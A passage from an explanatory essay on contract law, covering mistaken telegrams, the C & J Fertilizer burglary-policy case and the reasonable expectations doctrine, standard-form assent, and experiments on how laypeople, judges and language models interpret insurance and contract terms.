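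Maine's combination gives the company a reason to check messages, which on the invented figures is the best result for small orders that look normal. England's gives the receiver a reason to query orders, but for those small orders it would be cheaper for him to accept an occasional loss, so the rule would prevent few mistakes.

All these conclusions depend on error rates and costs that judges seldom know. Emery had no figures on how often telegraph clerks dropped a word or how many mistakes repetition caught. Without such figures, a court can only ask who seems to have had the better chance of preventing the mistake, which is close to asking who was at fault.

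### Four theories and four kinds of fault

Cohen connects each of his four objective theories with a different kind of fault. The last column of the table applies his classification to the telegrams.

| How a court determines intention | Where this approach predominates | The fault that matters | Application to the telegrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| From what the promisor showed the promisee, as the promisee reasonably understood it | Offer and acceptance | The promisor misled the promisee, and the court also considers how the promisee responded | Should the sender have had the message repeated, and should the receiver have queried it? |
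| From all the evidence except the parties' own testimony | Defences such as duress and one-sided mistake | The promisee took unfair advantage | Did the receiver notice the error and try to profit from it? |
| From the written text | The parol evidence rule and rules that require writing | A party failed to write down its terms or to read the other side's | Ayer wrote the right price, and his customer read the price he was given |
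| From an average or external standard | Trade usage, implied warranties and limits on damages | A party asserted an unusual meaning afterwards, or failed to learn the usual one or contract out of it | What do traders normally do to check an order of this size? |

The second approach also lets a promisor show that he was not at fault, and Ayer's original form would have helped him do so. The third works badly here because there are two texts and neither man was careless about the one he had. Emery's rule is closest to the first, since he considered how the error arose and whether the receiver should have noticed it.

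Yet Emery made the sender strictly liable, meaning that he bore the loss even if he had done nothing wrong. Cohen (2009), in *The Fault That Lies Within Our Contract Law*, describes strict liability in contract as "merely a fault-based presumption". In *How Fault Shapes Contract Law*, he adds that focusing only on whether the promisor could control his own performance overlooks opportunism by the promisee. *Ayer* partly fits Cohen's description, because the sender bears the loss unless the receiver ignored a warning sign. But under a true presumption of fault, the sender could escape liability by proving that he had been careful. Ayer could have shown that he wrote the message correctly. His only possible fault was not paying to have it repeated, which, on the invented figures, would have cost more than it was worth for an order of his size.

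Cohen's classification helps explain why no single justification fits all the cases, since a court concerned with a party's unfair advantage needs different evidence from one concerned with trade practice. Sage (2023), in *Reconciling Contract Law's Objective and Subjective Standards*, also declines to derive the law's objective and subjective standards from one abstract rationale.

### A bargain one party never chose

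A subjectivist can accept much of this and still object to the result in *Ayer*. People value contracts because they can decide for themselves which obligations to take on. Ayer decided to sell at $2.10 or not at all, and Emery himself called the result a liability the sender "never authorized, nor contemplated". Solan remarks that nobody speaks of "the freedom to be bound by something one did not intend". The subjectivist argues that if the law makes Ayer pay, it should be because he caused a loss, and he should pay only for that loss.

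Defenders of the objective theory can answer that the buyer's freedom matters too. He chose to buy on the basis of the offer he received, and cancelling the sale would upset his plans. Solan accepts that two people's autonomy can conflict in this way and uses reasonableness to decide between them, which favours an innocent hearer. But the buyer and seller stand to lose different things. A buyer whose contract fails can go back to the market, and compensation can repay what he spent in the meantime. If the court holds the seller to the wrong price, he has to give up his goods on terms he would have refused.

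A second answer is that traders who regularly send and receive telegrams may gain more from being able to trust the messages they get than they lose from occasional errors in the ones they send. This is a good argument for the rule as a policy, but it does not show that Ayer chose the rule, and it is a weak justification for applying the rule to someone who sends only one telegram in his life.

Emery's exception weakens the objection, because an error large enough to ruin the sender will usually look suspicious. If the telegram had offered Ayer's laths at twenty cents a thousand, the Philadelphia customer could not have held him to the price. But the change from three rifles to fifty gave no obvious sign of a mistake, because fifty was the number the parties had discussed. Under Emery's rule that buyer would probably have had to pay for 47 rifles he had never ordered, although the seller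 could have taken them back and been fully compensated for carriage and any lost sales.

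## The burglary policy: assent to standard terms nobody reads

Ayer's customer had read the price he accepted, but people who buy insurance usually accept many pages they have not read, and the agent who sells the policy may not have read them either. C & J Fertilizer, which ran a plant in Olds, Iowa, learned about one of the terms in its policy after a burglary in April 1970.

Employees locked the outside doors on Saturday 18 April. On Monday those doors were still locked, but someone had broken into an inner storeroom, leaving tool marks on its door. Farm chemicals and office equipment worth almost $10,000 were gone. A truck had left tyre tracks in the mud by the warehouse's plexiglass door. An investigating officer found that he could open that door without marking it by leaning on it while turning the locked handle.

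C & J had two policies from Allied Mutual, and both covered loss by burglary. The definition of burglary, on page three, required a forced entry that left visible marks or physical damage on "the exterior of the premises at the place of such entry". The burglar had left none there, so Allied refused to pay. The trial judge found the definition unambiguous and ruled for Allied. The Iowa Supreme Court reversed, five to four, in *C & J Fertilizer, Inc. v. Allied Mutual Insurance Co* (1975).

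### Why the duty to read favours the insurer

Under the duty to read, a contract document binds the person who signs or accepts it, whether or not he has read it. Nobody can sue him for not reading, but he cannot use his ignorance as an excuse. The rule follows from the objective theory, because an insurer that sends out a policy and receives a premium sees a customer accepting the whole document, not just the parts he read. The same reasoning would ordinarily bind even the Florida tile retailer to its unread Italian form. The rule is also practical, since an insurer could hardly set a premium if its liability depended on which pages each customer had read.

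The ordinary rules of interpretation did not help C & J either. Courts read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, but "exterior" is not ambiguous. The wording was also old. The policy in *Stamey's, Inc. v. Travelers Indemnity Co* (1937), a North Carolina case, already required visible marks on the outside of the building. Justice LeGrand, who wrote the Iowa dissent, explained that insurers used such clauses to avoid paying for inside jobs and that most courts had upheld them. The trial judge thought the evidence was just as consistent with an employee using a key as with a break-in.

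A court that sympathised with the policyholder could always claim to find an ambiguity. Robert Keeton, a Harvard law professor, wrote in 1970 that courts had sometimes invented one and then resolved it against the insurer. The Iowa majority quoted a warning that this approach invites drafters to try again with clearer wording. It also leaves later courts without guidance on which terms are unacceptable, because judges pretend that each decision is about what the words mean.

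### What C & J expected

Justice Reynoldson, writing for the majority, began with how the policy was sold rather than with its text. Allied's agent knew that C & J would be handling farm chemicals. He inspected the building, suggested some security measures and said that there would have to be visible evidence of a burglary, but nobody mentioned that the evidence had to be on the building's exterior. The policy arrived later. C & J's president, a farmer with a high school education, looked at the types and amounts of cover but could not recall reading the definition of burglary. The agent was astonished when Allied refused the claim, and testified that "the thought didn't enter my mind that it wasn't covered".

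Reynoldson concluded that C & J should have expected Allied to exclude inside jobs and to require visible evidence that an outsider was responsible. The tyre tracks and the broken inner door were evidence of that kind. C & J had no reason to expect a definition that made payment depend on how skilfully the burglar opened the outside door.

The majority gave three grounds for its decision. One was unconscionability, which allows a court to refuse to enforce a grossly unfair term. Another was an implied warranty that an insurance policy, like goods in a shop, will be fit for its purpose, but only three judges supported that ground. The third was the doctrine of reasonable expectations, as Keeton had proposed it in *Insurance Law Rights at Variance with Policy Provisions* (1970). Under it, courts would honour what applicants could reasonably expect of their insurance "even though painstaking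 study of the policy provisions would have negated those expectations". Keeton's test is objective, but its reasonable person is a buyer thinking about what he has bought, whereas the duty to read assumes a buyer who works through page three of the policy.

LeGrand objected that a C & J officer had testified to knowing about the clause because "it was just like the insurance policy I have on my farm". The majority said it had searched the record and found no such knowledge. If LeGrand was right, C & J should have lost even under Keeton's doctrine, since nobody can reasonably expect cover that he knows he does not have. LeGrand also pointed out that two years earlier the court had refused to help a driver who had not read his policy and whom the insurer had not misled. The agent's remark about visible evidence distinguishes the two cases, but the majority obscured this by writing at length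 about mass advertising, though nobody had shown that it influenced C & J.

### Blanket assent

Keeton's doctrine protects the customer's expectations but does not explain why the rest of an unread form should bind him. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn offered an explanation in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), which the majority also quoted. A customer specifically agrees to the broad type of transaction and to a few "dickered" terms, which he has bargained over. He also gives "a blanket assent" to whatever else is on the form, as long as it is not unreasonable or indecent and does not undercut the dickered terms. In the burglary case, cover for stolen chemicals was a dickered term. The blanket assent included the definition on page three, unless the definition took away too much of that cover.

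Section 211 of the *Restatement (Second)* turns a similar idea into a rule with three parts:

1. A customer who accepts a document that he has reason to recognise as a standard form adopts all its terms.
2. Where reasonable, a court gives the form the same meaning for all customers in a similar position, whatever each of them knew about its terms.
3. A term drops out if the other party "has reason to believe" that the customer would not have accepted the document had he known the term was there.

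The third part concerns what the drafter knew about the customer rather than what the customer understood. When a court interprets the policy, the insurer is the speaker and the customer is the recipient. When the customer accepts the policy, the roles reverse, and section 211(3) depends on what a reasonable insurer would take that acceptance to mean. An insurer that knows its customers do not read page three cannot treat a signature as approval of everything on it. For much the same reason, Hartog could not hold the sellers to their mispriced offer of hare skins.

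According to the official comment on section 211, the negotiations can show what the drafter had reason to believe. So can a term that is bizarre or oppressive, guts something the parties expressly agreed on, or defeats the main purpose of the transaction. The inference is stronger if the customer had no chance to read the term or if it was hard to find. The comment compares the customer to a debtor who gives his creditor a cheque with the amount left blank, which does not authorise the creditor to fill in an infinite sum.

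### Applying section 211(3) to the policy

The Iowa judges had only a draft of the section, but the final version applies to C & J's policies as follows:

1. C & J accepted documents that it must have recognised as standard forms. The definition of burglary is therefore included unless section 211(3) removes it.
2. The definition means the same for C & J as for every other policyholder. It requires marks on the outside, so Allied owes nothing if the definition stands.
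3. Allied's agent had authority to commit the company to cover, so it is fair to treat his knowledge as Allied's. He knew that C & J wanted to insure chemicals against burglary, and he had told it to expect a requirement of visible evidence.
4. Some of the evidence suggests that C & J would have objected to the clause. It narrowed the main risk that the parties had discussed, and it appeared in six-point type among the definitions instead of with the exclusions. But the clause was common and had an honest purpose, and Allied had issued one of the two policies a year before the burglary.
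5. The last step is to decide whether Allied had reason to believe that C & J would have refused the policy if it had known about the clause.

The court never made a finding on the fifth point. C & J would have preferred a policy without the clause, but if other insurers used the same wording, or charged much more to leave it out, C & J might have bought the policy anyway and fitted a stronger door. Section 211(3) requires more than a preference for better terms. The decision therefore fits the *Restatement* less well than it fits Keeton's doctrine, which depends only on what the buyer could reasonably expect. Allied also weakened its case by offering no evidence that the clause was commercially reasonable or that C & J should have anticipated it.

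### "Like reading a book"

Section 211(3) is easier to apply when the agent has made a specific promise. Darner Motor Sales leased cars in Arizona, and one of its rental forms stated that customers had liability cover of $100,000 for each injured person. In 1975 Joel Darner noticed that his new policy covered renters for only $15,000 and complained to Doxsee, the insurer's agent. According to Darner and his former sales manager, Doxsee told him not to worry because a separate umbrella policy would make up the difference. Doxsee could not recall the conversation.

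Darner never read the umbrella policy, which filled a loose-leaf binder. He said it was "like reading a book" and that he did not think he needed to read it after talking to Doxsee. The policy contained the higher limits, but its definition of "insured" left out people who leased cars. A customer later injured a pedestrian, who recovered $60,000, but the insurer paid only $15,000.

The lower courts ruled for the insurer because Darner had not read the policy. In *Darner Motor Sales, Inc. v. Universal Underwriters Insurance* (1984), the Arizona Supreme Court rejected that reasoning, adopted section 211 and held that the dispute needed a trial. If Doxsee had given the assurance and Darner was justified in relying on it, the insurer could not use the definition to defeat the claim. Darner had complained about the limits, so Doxsee had reason to know that he would not accept a term that restored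 them.

Justice Feldman used an earlier Arizona case to show what goes wrong when courts look for the parties' intention in terms that neither of them wrote or discussed. A motor home had overturned when its driver swerved to avoid an animal. The policy would have covered the accident if he had hit the animal. The court held that the parties had intended "colliding" to require contact, so they had not intended to cover an accident caused by avoiding the animal. Feldman doubted that the owners had formed that intention.

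He also saw that Keeton's doctrine needed a limit, because most policyholders expect their insurance to cover every loss. He would protect only expectations induced by a promise, not "the fervent hope usually engendered by loss". Arizona has since extended the doctrine. Halpern and Agne (2012), in *Arizona's Curious Contribution to the Law of Contractual Arbitration*, report that the state's highest court first applied section 211(3) outside insurance in a 1992 case against an abortion clinic. In *Philadelphia Indemnity Insurance v. Barerra* (2001), the court used it to strike out a drink-driving exclusion. In its guide, the law firm JSH (2025) still names *Darner* as the source of the state's doctrine.

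### Courts that refuse the doctrine

*Read But Not Understood?* (Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues, 2026) reports that many other courts have rejected or largely abandoned the reasonable expectations doctrine. It cites decisions from Utah, Washington and Florida, and a federal decision applying Texas law. Some of these courts think existing doctrines protect policyholders well enough, or see no reason to treat insurance differently from other contracts. Critics also complain that the doctrine is so vague that judges can use it to provide cover that a policy clearly excludes.

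In 1998, Florida's highest court argued that the doctrine is unnecessary when a term is ambiguous, because courts already read ambiguous terms against the insurer. Applying it to a clear term, the court reasoned, would rewrite the contract and upset the basis on which the insurer set its premiums.

The point about premiums is serious, because other policyholders may eventually pay for cover that the insurer did not price. But an insurer that wants to rely on a surprising clause can have its agent mention it, which in C & J's case would have taken one sentence. The doctrine rewrites the contract only if the contract consists of the printed text, which Llewellyn and Feldman denied.

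### The sealed envelope

Randy Barnett, whose consent theory bases contracts on outward consent to a transfer of rights, argued in *Consenting to Form Contracts* (Fordham Law Review) that people really do consent to terms they have not read. He imagined promising a close friend to do whatever the friend writes down and seals in an envelope. The person who promises does not know what he will have to do, but he knows that he is committing himself. Someone who signs a form or clicks "I agree" similarly shows that he intends the unread terms to bind him. Barnett made an exception for radically unexpected terms. Allied's definition might have fallen outside that exception, since insurers had used similar wording for decades.

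Margaret Jane Radin rejected this kind of argument in *Boilerplate* (2013). She objected that if ignorance counts as consent, consent is no longer a good reason to enforce a contract. A person who does not know that a clause exists has not chosen it, and he may have no alternative if every supplier uses the same one. She also argued that firms use mass-produced forms to cancel rights that legislatures have given people, such as the right to sue. Reynoldson had made a related point in the burglary case, contrasting laws passed by elected representatives with rules imposed by "private lawmakers".

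Barnett's example is persuasive partly because the envelope comes from a friend, who presumably wants what is good for the other person. An insurer drafts its form partly to limit what it pays. But if unread terms never bound anyone, a court would have to invent rules for ordinary matters such as how to report a loss, and few customers would object to the form's rules on those matters. Radin's argument is strongest against terms that take away something the customer thought he had bought or already had by law.

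The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Consumer Contracts* (2024) is closer to Barnett on how terms enter a contract. Under section 2, standard terms generally bind a consumer who agrees to the transaction after receiving reasonable notice of the terms and a reasonable opportunity to review them, whether or not he reads them. Courts can still refuse to enforce unconscionable or deceptive terms, which addresses some of Radin's concerns. Schwarcz and colleagues also cite a comment on section 4 as support for the doctrine of reasonable expectations. The rules would not have covered C & J or Darner, because they protect people buying for personal or household purposes and both buyers were businesses.

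### What homeowners understand when they read

An opportunity to review terms does little for someone who would misunderstand them. To test whether people do misunderstand them, Schwarcz and colleagues recruited 2,500 American homeowners who had helped choose or renew a homeowners policy. They kept 2,440 after discarding incomplete answers and those of people who failed an attention check. Of these, 974 answered from general knowledge about what a typical policy would cover, while the other 1,466 saw the relevant excerpts from the most common American homeowners form.

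Each person considered several invented losses and rated how likely each was to be covered, on a five-point scale from "definitely not covered" to "definitely covered". The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it was "probably" or "definitely" in the right direction. The table gives the share of accurate answers for the seven losses on which the researchers judged the policy clear.

| Invented loss | Correct answer | Without the text | With the text | Change in percentage points |
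|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earthquake damages the house | Not covered | 39.1% | 72.6% | +33.5 |
| A customer of a home business slips on the front walkway | Not covered | 47.9% | 63.6% | +15.7 |
| A guest at a small gathering slips on the front walkway | Covered | 52.3% | 65.7% | +13.4 |
| A deck collapses because of termites the owner knew about | Not covered | 58.8% | 59.8% | +1.0 |
| A deck collapses because of hidden termites | Not covered | 39.0% | 20.2% | −18.8 |
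| An earthquake causes a fire that damages the house | Covered | 62.0% | 37.1% | −24.9 |
| A switch that the owner had seen sparking causes a fire | Covered | 53.0% | 20.7% | −32.3 |

The two earthquake questions used the same excerpt, which covers physical damage, excludes damage from earthquakes, and then restores cover for fires that earthquakes cause. Readers who stopped at the exclusion would know that damage from shaking isn't covered but would miss the cover for fire. In the switch question, the policy excludes losses from "neglect". A later definition limits neglect to failing to protect property at or after the time of a loss, although the word alone seems to include ignoring a dangerous switch.

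The researchers suggest that people read until they think they have the answer, then stop or pay less attention. They call this explanation speculative because their data cannot distinguish someone who stopped reading from someone who read on and misunderstood. Two of the researchers, both insurance law scholars, made the same kind of mistake. They classified the collapse from hidden termites as covered until several AI models pointed to a later clause, under which damage to a deck counts only if it results directly from the collapse of a building.

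Reading also made people more confident on six of the seven questions. On the question about hidden termites, the share who were very or extremely confident rose from 32 to 57 per cent, while the share who were right fell by almost half. Insurance sophistication, income and race made no consistent difference. But the evidence on sophistication is weak, because only 170 people met the researchers' main definition of a sophisticated buyer, and they were divided between the two groups.

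The researchers counted answers in the middle of the scale as inaccurate, so 20 per cent accuracy does not mean that 80 per cent believed the opposite. Someone whose house had burned would also probably read more carefully than a survey participant. But the participants had only short, relevant excerpts to read, while a real policyholder has to find the right passage first.

### Which reader is reasonable?

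Schwarcz and colleagues argue that the duty to read becomes incoherent if people cannot understand the terms when they try. Their results support this for only some clauses, since reading helped on three of the seven questions. It is hard to say that someone took the risk of not reading the clause about hidden termites when reading it would probably have misled him.

The results also show that a "reasonable reader" can mean either someone who reads to the end and combines every definition, exclusion and exception correctly, or a typical policyholder, who often does not. Learned Hand had to choose between an expert and an ordinary reader in *Gaunt v. John Hancock Mutual Life Insurance Co.* (1947), where a man died after completing his application for life insurance but before the company's head office approved it. The form stated that cover would run from the date he completed the application,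 but also made it conditional on approval before his death. Hand accepted that an underwriter might take this to mean there was no cover without approval, but he held the company to an ordinary applicant's understanding that cover had already begun.

A court could not always give a policy the meaning that typical readers take from it. In the two fire scenarios, most people who saw the text failed to recognise that they had cover, so that rule would give homeowners less than the insurer had promised. Schwarcz and colleagues avoid this by using misunderstanding only as a defence for the consumer. They would let a court refuse to enforce a term against a consumer who produces a survey showing that typical consumers cannot understand it. The term would keep its meaning, so the homeowners with fire damage could still claim.

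Such surveys could also matter under section 211(3), because an insurer that has seen the results can no longer assume that its customers understood what they accepted. But the results would not settle the hardest point in the burglary case. Even if Allied had tested its definition and found that most buyers thought a broken inner door was enough, it might not have had reason to believe that they would have refused to buy the policy had they understood it.

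## Experiments on how people read contracts and judge consent

The homeowners misread clauses that the researchers considered clear, so their answers could be checked against a correct reading. Courts often have to decide whether a text is clear at all. Judges make that decision largely on their own sense of how people use English, and it can determine whether they hear evidence of the negotiations or whether they read a policy against the insurer.

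### Pollution and earth movement

Solan and colleagues tested how reliable such a sense is. They recruited 120 people from the queue at a concession stand in a busy park and gave each of them one story about an insurance claim. In one story, workers who tested sandblasting equipment breathed in contaminated sand and developed a lung disease. In the other, a ski lodge set off dynamite to level some ground, and the shock damaged a house a quarter of a mile away. Depending on the story, participants had to say whether "pollution" had caused the illness or whether "earth movement" had caused the damage. They also estimated how many people in 100 would agree with them. Courts had reached conflicting decisions about both terms.

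The researchers then gave the stories to 64 state and federal judges at a conference. The table compares the share of people who gave each answer with those same people's average estimate of that share. The judges estimated how other judges would answer.

| Answer | Laypeople who gave it | Their estimate | Judges who gave it | Their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution: yes | 45.0% | 60.5% | 12.1% | 69.5% |
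| Pollution: no | 41.7% | 63.4% | 60.6% | 68.8% |
| Pollution: can't decide | 13.3% | 38.4% | 27.3% | 77.2% |
| Earth movement: yes | 40.0% | 67.4% | 22.6% | 71.0% |
| Earth movement: no | 40.0% | 63.1% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Earth movement: can't decide | 20.0% | 36.5% | 6.5% | 79.0% |

False consensus bias is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's view. Laypeople overestimated agreement by an average of 19 percentage points on pollution and 24 on earth movement. The judges overestimated agreement among themselves by 26 and 15 points, respectively, and also overestimated how many laypeople would agree with them.

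The laypeople were almost evenly divided, so neither reading had a strong claim to be the ordinary one, yet both sides thought they were in the majority. The judges agreed with each other far more. Whichever answer they gave, they guessed on average that around 70 to 80 per cent of their colleagues agreed with them. That was almost exactly right for those who found no earth movement, but the seven who did find it estimated their support at 71 per cent when the true figure was 23. Such a guess is reasonable for a judge who knows only her own answer, but it is a poor basis for calling a text plain, because a judge with an unusual reading will feel as well supported as one with a common reading.

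Knowing about the bias may not prevent it. Solan and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologists Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement asked students to predict how others would answer a personality test, and students who had learned about the bias still showed it.

Sympathy for policyholders does not seem to explain the laypeople's answers. Half of them saw a version in which "yes" meant that the insurer had to pay, and half saw one in which "yes" meant that it did not have to pay, but the two groups answered alike. The judges saw only the second version, so their greater agreement may come from a shared understanding of the words or from a professional habit of reading exclusions narrowly.

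People disagree most about unusual examples. The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay asked 67 people about a man who eats a cake and denies it, and all of them said he lied. They also asked about a man who calls in sick so that he can go to a match, not realising that his slight stomach ache is food poisoning. This time 57 per cent said he lied, 31 per cent said he did not, and the rest could not decide. In a typical lie, the statement is false, the speaker knows it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. People who agree that such a statement is a lie may never discover that they disagree about which of these features a lie must have. Parties to an insurance policy can likewise agree that a mudslide is "earth movement" without noticing that they would disagree about whether the term covers earth moved by dynamite.

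Solan and colleagues conclude that judges should treat disagreement among courts as evidence that a term is ambiguous. An Ohio court went further in 1934, holding that conflicting decisions conclusively show ambiguity. In 1992 a federal appeals court refused to follow that rule in a case about furnace fumes, because it thought Ohio law required it to apply language it found plain. The experiments support giving the conflict some weight, since a judge's confidence in her own reading is a poor guide to what others think. But courts sometimes disagree for reasons other than how they read ordinary English. A federal court in Kansas held that scrap metal in cattle feed was unambiguously pollution, because the policy defined the term to include any solid contaminant and Kansas courts follow such definitions. The Illinois Supreme Court limited similar language to what people traditionally call environmental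 pollution.

### Twenty-five more terms

Two terms tested on people queuing in a park are a narrow basis for conclusions about contracts in general. In *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) tested 25 insurance terms. They recruited 1,380 people online in the United States and kept the answers of 1,338.

The researchers wrote 46 stories, each in three versions. In one story, Tom has insurance for "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". In the version they considered plainly covered, a wind of that strength damages his roof. In the version they considered plainly not covered, the same wind is blowing, but Tom damages the roof by dropping a toolbox when his phone rings. In the disputed version, the wind drives waves from a lake into the house. Each participant read one version of each kind, each from a different story.

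On the disputed stories, people overestimated agreement with their own answers by an average of 15 points. On the supposedly plain stories, 89 per cent of participants agreed with the researchers when the researchers thought a loss was covered, but only 72 per cent agreed when the researchers thought it was not. The researchers acknowledge that they probably showed some false consensus bias themselves when writing the stories. Participants may instead have leaned towards the policyholder, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

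Some clauses did have an ordinary reading. In one story, lightning causes a power cut, and a man takes a candle up to his attic, drops it and burns the roof. Only 3 per cent of participants thought that his insurance cover for "damage caused by a storm" applied. On some stories where most people agreed, participants even slightly underestimated the agreement. So only some clauses have a single ordinary reading, and people are not good at telling which ones.

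The clauses were short and adapted from an insurer's materials for customers, and the participants had no money at stake. A policyholder whose roof had burned would read more carefully, but would also have a reason to prefer one answer.

### Settling disputes by survey

If readers cannot tell how many people share their interpretation of a contract, a court could use a survey to find out. Omri Ben-Shahar and Lior Strahilevitz proposed this in *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments* (2017). A large, representative group would read the disputed language, and the court would adopt the meaning that a majority chose. Courts already accept surveys in trademark cases, often to determine whether customers confuse two brands. Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz tried their method on real contract disputes that courts had found difficult.

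A survey replaces a judge's guess about the reasonable recipient with evidence about actual readers, but it helps less when those readers are evenly divided. In the pollution study, 27 laypeople said yes, 25 said no and eight could not decide, so no answer had a majority. A larger sample might show that one answer was slightly more popular, but that would not make the other unreasonable. A court would do better to treat such a result as showing that the clause is ambiguous, and then apply its usual rules for ambiguous terms.

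Critics of the method also object that survey respondents read contract terms that customers skip. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 people shopping online for software and found that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence. A survey shows how people who are paid to read a clause understand it, which may be quite different from what customers believed they were buying.

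This objection matters little under the duty to read, because the survey then shows what a customer who read the clause would probably understand. But a survey about reasonable expectations should ask people what they expect without showing them the clause, as the 2026 study of homeowners did with one of its groups. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) points out that even then, people who are used to harsh terms may report that they expect them, because consumers learn what to expect from the contracts that firms give them. Surveys are also expensive, which favours firms over individual customers.

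The survey method is least suited to contracts that two parties negotiated for themselves. A survey of the public about the word "chicken" would not have shown Friendly what a New York seller could take a Swiss buyer to mean. To judge that, respondents would have had to consider the price, the grading regulations and Stovicek's answer, as a jury would.

### What people think makes a contract

Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman (2015), in *The Common Sense of Contract Formation*, used four questionnaire studies to investigate what people think turns a conversation into a contract. They asked what people knew about the rules on offer and acceptance, formalities, acceptances sent by post and terms that arrive after a purchase. They also examined whether believing that a contract exists changes how people behave.

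"The Common Sense of Contract Formation" mainly found that people associate contracts almost entirely with formalising a deal rather than with agreeing to it. Under contract law, what matters is mostly the agreement. In Embry v. Hargadine, McKittrick Dry Goods Co., for example, a brief conversation with a busy employer could form a contract even though nobody signed anything.

People also became more committed to a deal when they learned that a contract had been legally formed, even if there was no formal penalty for backing out. In other situations the legal rule made little difference because people treated informal promises and exchanges as serious moral obligations, so someone who misunderstands when a contract becomes binding can still act as if they understood the law correctly.

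When the mistake does matter, it can hurt either side. Someone who believes nothing is binding until he signs may say yes casually and find that he has made a contract. Someone who believes he already has a contract may stop looking for alternatives while the other side is still free to leave.

These results support the objective theory less than they first seem to, because a formality is an outward sign, but so is a nod or a thumbs-up. They may even count against enforcing agreements made that way. If most people think a deal is not final until somebody signs, a reasonable hearer should perhaps take a casual yes as provisional. Ordinary people's beliefs about contract law would then affect what their words reasonably convey. The effect should be smaller between traders who have already treated "Yup" as final several times.

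In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Roseanna Sommers found that most laypeople thought a person who was deceived into agreeing had still consented. She tested more than two dozen stories in which someone obtains agreement by fraud, in settings that included surgery, police searches, sex and contracts. Philosophers, by contrast, commonly hold that a person who agrees because of a lie about something important has not really consented.

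Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers examined this point in consumer contracts in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud* (2020). In their scenarios, a seller lies about a product, and the buyer signs, without reading it, a document that contradicts the lie. Lay respondents tended to think that the buyer had consented and that a court would enforce the document, but people with legal training did not.

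These answers suggest that laypeople give great weight to outward agreement, even when the person who agreed had false beliefs about the deal. They do not show that laypeople approve of the result. Someone may say that a patient consented to an operation and also think that the surgeon who lied to her did something terrible, because they may take "consented" to mean only that she agreed.

Comparing deceived consent with informed consent does not test whether people give priority to a speaker's private intention or to a hearer's reasonable understanding. To test that, an experimenter would have to keep the formalities constant and separately vary what the speaker meant and what the hearer had reason to think. In one story, Zehmer would whisper to his wife that he was joking, and Lucy would not hear him. In another, Lucy would overhear. Participants who found a contract only in the first story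 would be applying something like the courts' test, while those who found one in neither would be giving priority to Zehmer's intention.

### Hiding a term that the parties wrote

It is hard to measure how accurately people interpret contracts because nobody has an agreed list of correct answers. Arbel and Hoffman tried to create one. They took real contracts, hid a clause in each and asked readers to predict from the rest of the document how it would resolve an invented dispute. They began with three:

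- A musician has to cancel a show after a fall. Under the hidden clause, his booking agency keeps its commission unless its own gross negligence prevented the show.
- An injured worker accepts a $60,000 settlement without telling his lawyers. The hidden clause entitles them to their full percentage fee.
- A tea company tells its supplier that it expects to need an extra 110,000 bottles, then refuses to take them. The hidden clause lets the supplier charge for stock it holds because of a forecast.

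The readers were 465 laypeople recruited online, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice. Six large language models each did the task twenty times without internet access. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

Laypeople chose the right answer 55 per cent of the time, law students did slightly better, and the lawyers and judges reached 59 per cent, but the differences between these groups were not statistically significant. The models were right 88 per cent of the time, though their advantage varied between contracts. On the musician's contract, laypeople scored 32 per cent and the leading models more than 90 per cent. On the bottle contract, the models did no better than laypeople. The lawyers did worse than both, mostly because they assumed that the tea company would owe money only for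 signed purchase orders. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that the lawyers' experience had led them to expect the usual arrangement.

A follow-up question about the details was harder. About 26 per cent of people got both questions right, compared with 54 per cent for the models. On the bottles, the models gave the wrong price in all 84 runs that had correctly found the tea company liable. In 81 of those runs, they chose the price printed at the start of the contract.

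Arbel and Hoffman also tested the models on 119 contracts from recent company filings, most of them from 2026. Overall accuracy was 87 per cent, ranging from 98 per cent on promissory notes to 61 per cent on clauses about who compensates whom for losses. The models were right 94 per cent of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or market rule, but 60 per cent of the time when it departed from that rule. These last two figures are only suggestive, because an AI model decided which clauses were usual. All six models missed the same five clauses, each of which reversed the usual rule. One of them let a licensee pass its rights on to anyone without asking the owner.

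No human readers took part in this larger test, so the comparison between people and machines depends on three contracts.

### Intention, convention or market practice?

Arbel and Hoffman present the result as evidence that a contract reveals more about the parties' actual deal than scholars have supposed. However, when the models were given only the questions and the titles of the first three contracts, they still scored 68 per cent, compared with 88 per cent with the full text and an expected 25 per cent from guessing. About two-thirds of their success above chance therefore did not depend on the text, but reflected market practice, meaning what contracts of a given type normally provide.

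The rest of the models' accuracy came from the text of the particular contract. Without the text of the musician's contract, their accuracy on it fell almost to chance. When the researchers rewrote the three contracts to favour the other side, overall accuracy fell to 60 per cent. They describe the models as too slow to change their predictions.

The experiment provides little evidence about conventional meaning, because the readers never saw the words they had to predict. It also doesn't measure private intention directly, since an answer counted as correct if it matched what the parties had signed, whether or not either of them had thought about the clause. If the researchers had hidden the definition of burglary in C & J's policy, a model trained on such policies might well have predicted that the building's exterior had to show marks, and that answer would have counted as correct. But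 the dispute in that case was about whether C & J had agreed to that requirement. The signed text is much better evidence of what the parties meant when both sides negotiated the clause.

A hidden clause also differs from a real gap. When parties write a clause, they often refer to its subject elsewhere in the contract. Another section of the musician's contract stated that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission, which gave a careful reader most of the answer. A contract that never dealt with cancellation would probably contain no such sentence. Parties may also leave a gap because they disagreed, in which case they had no shared intention to recover. Arbel and Hoffman accept both points and do not claim that the method works for gaps left by disagreement.

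Deciding which answers were correct itself required some interpretation. One of the answers about the bottles marked wrong was that the tea company had to pay because the supplier had held them for a long time. The hidden clause mentions stock held for more than three months, and the supplier had held these bottles for several months. Arbel and Hoffman explain why they preferred the answer based on the forecast, but they concede that the clause is awkwardly written and that the other answer is tempting.

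### The critics

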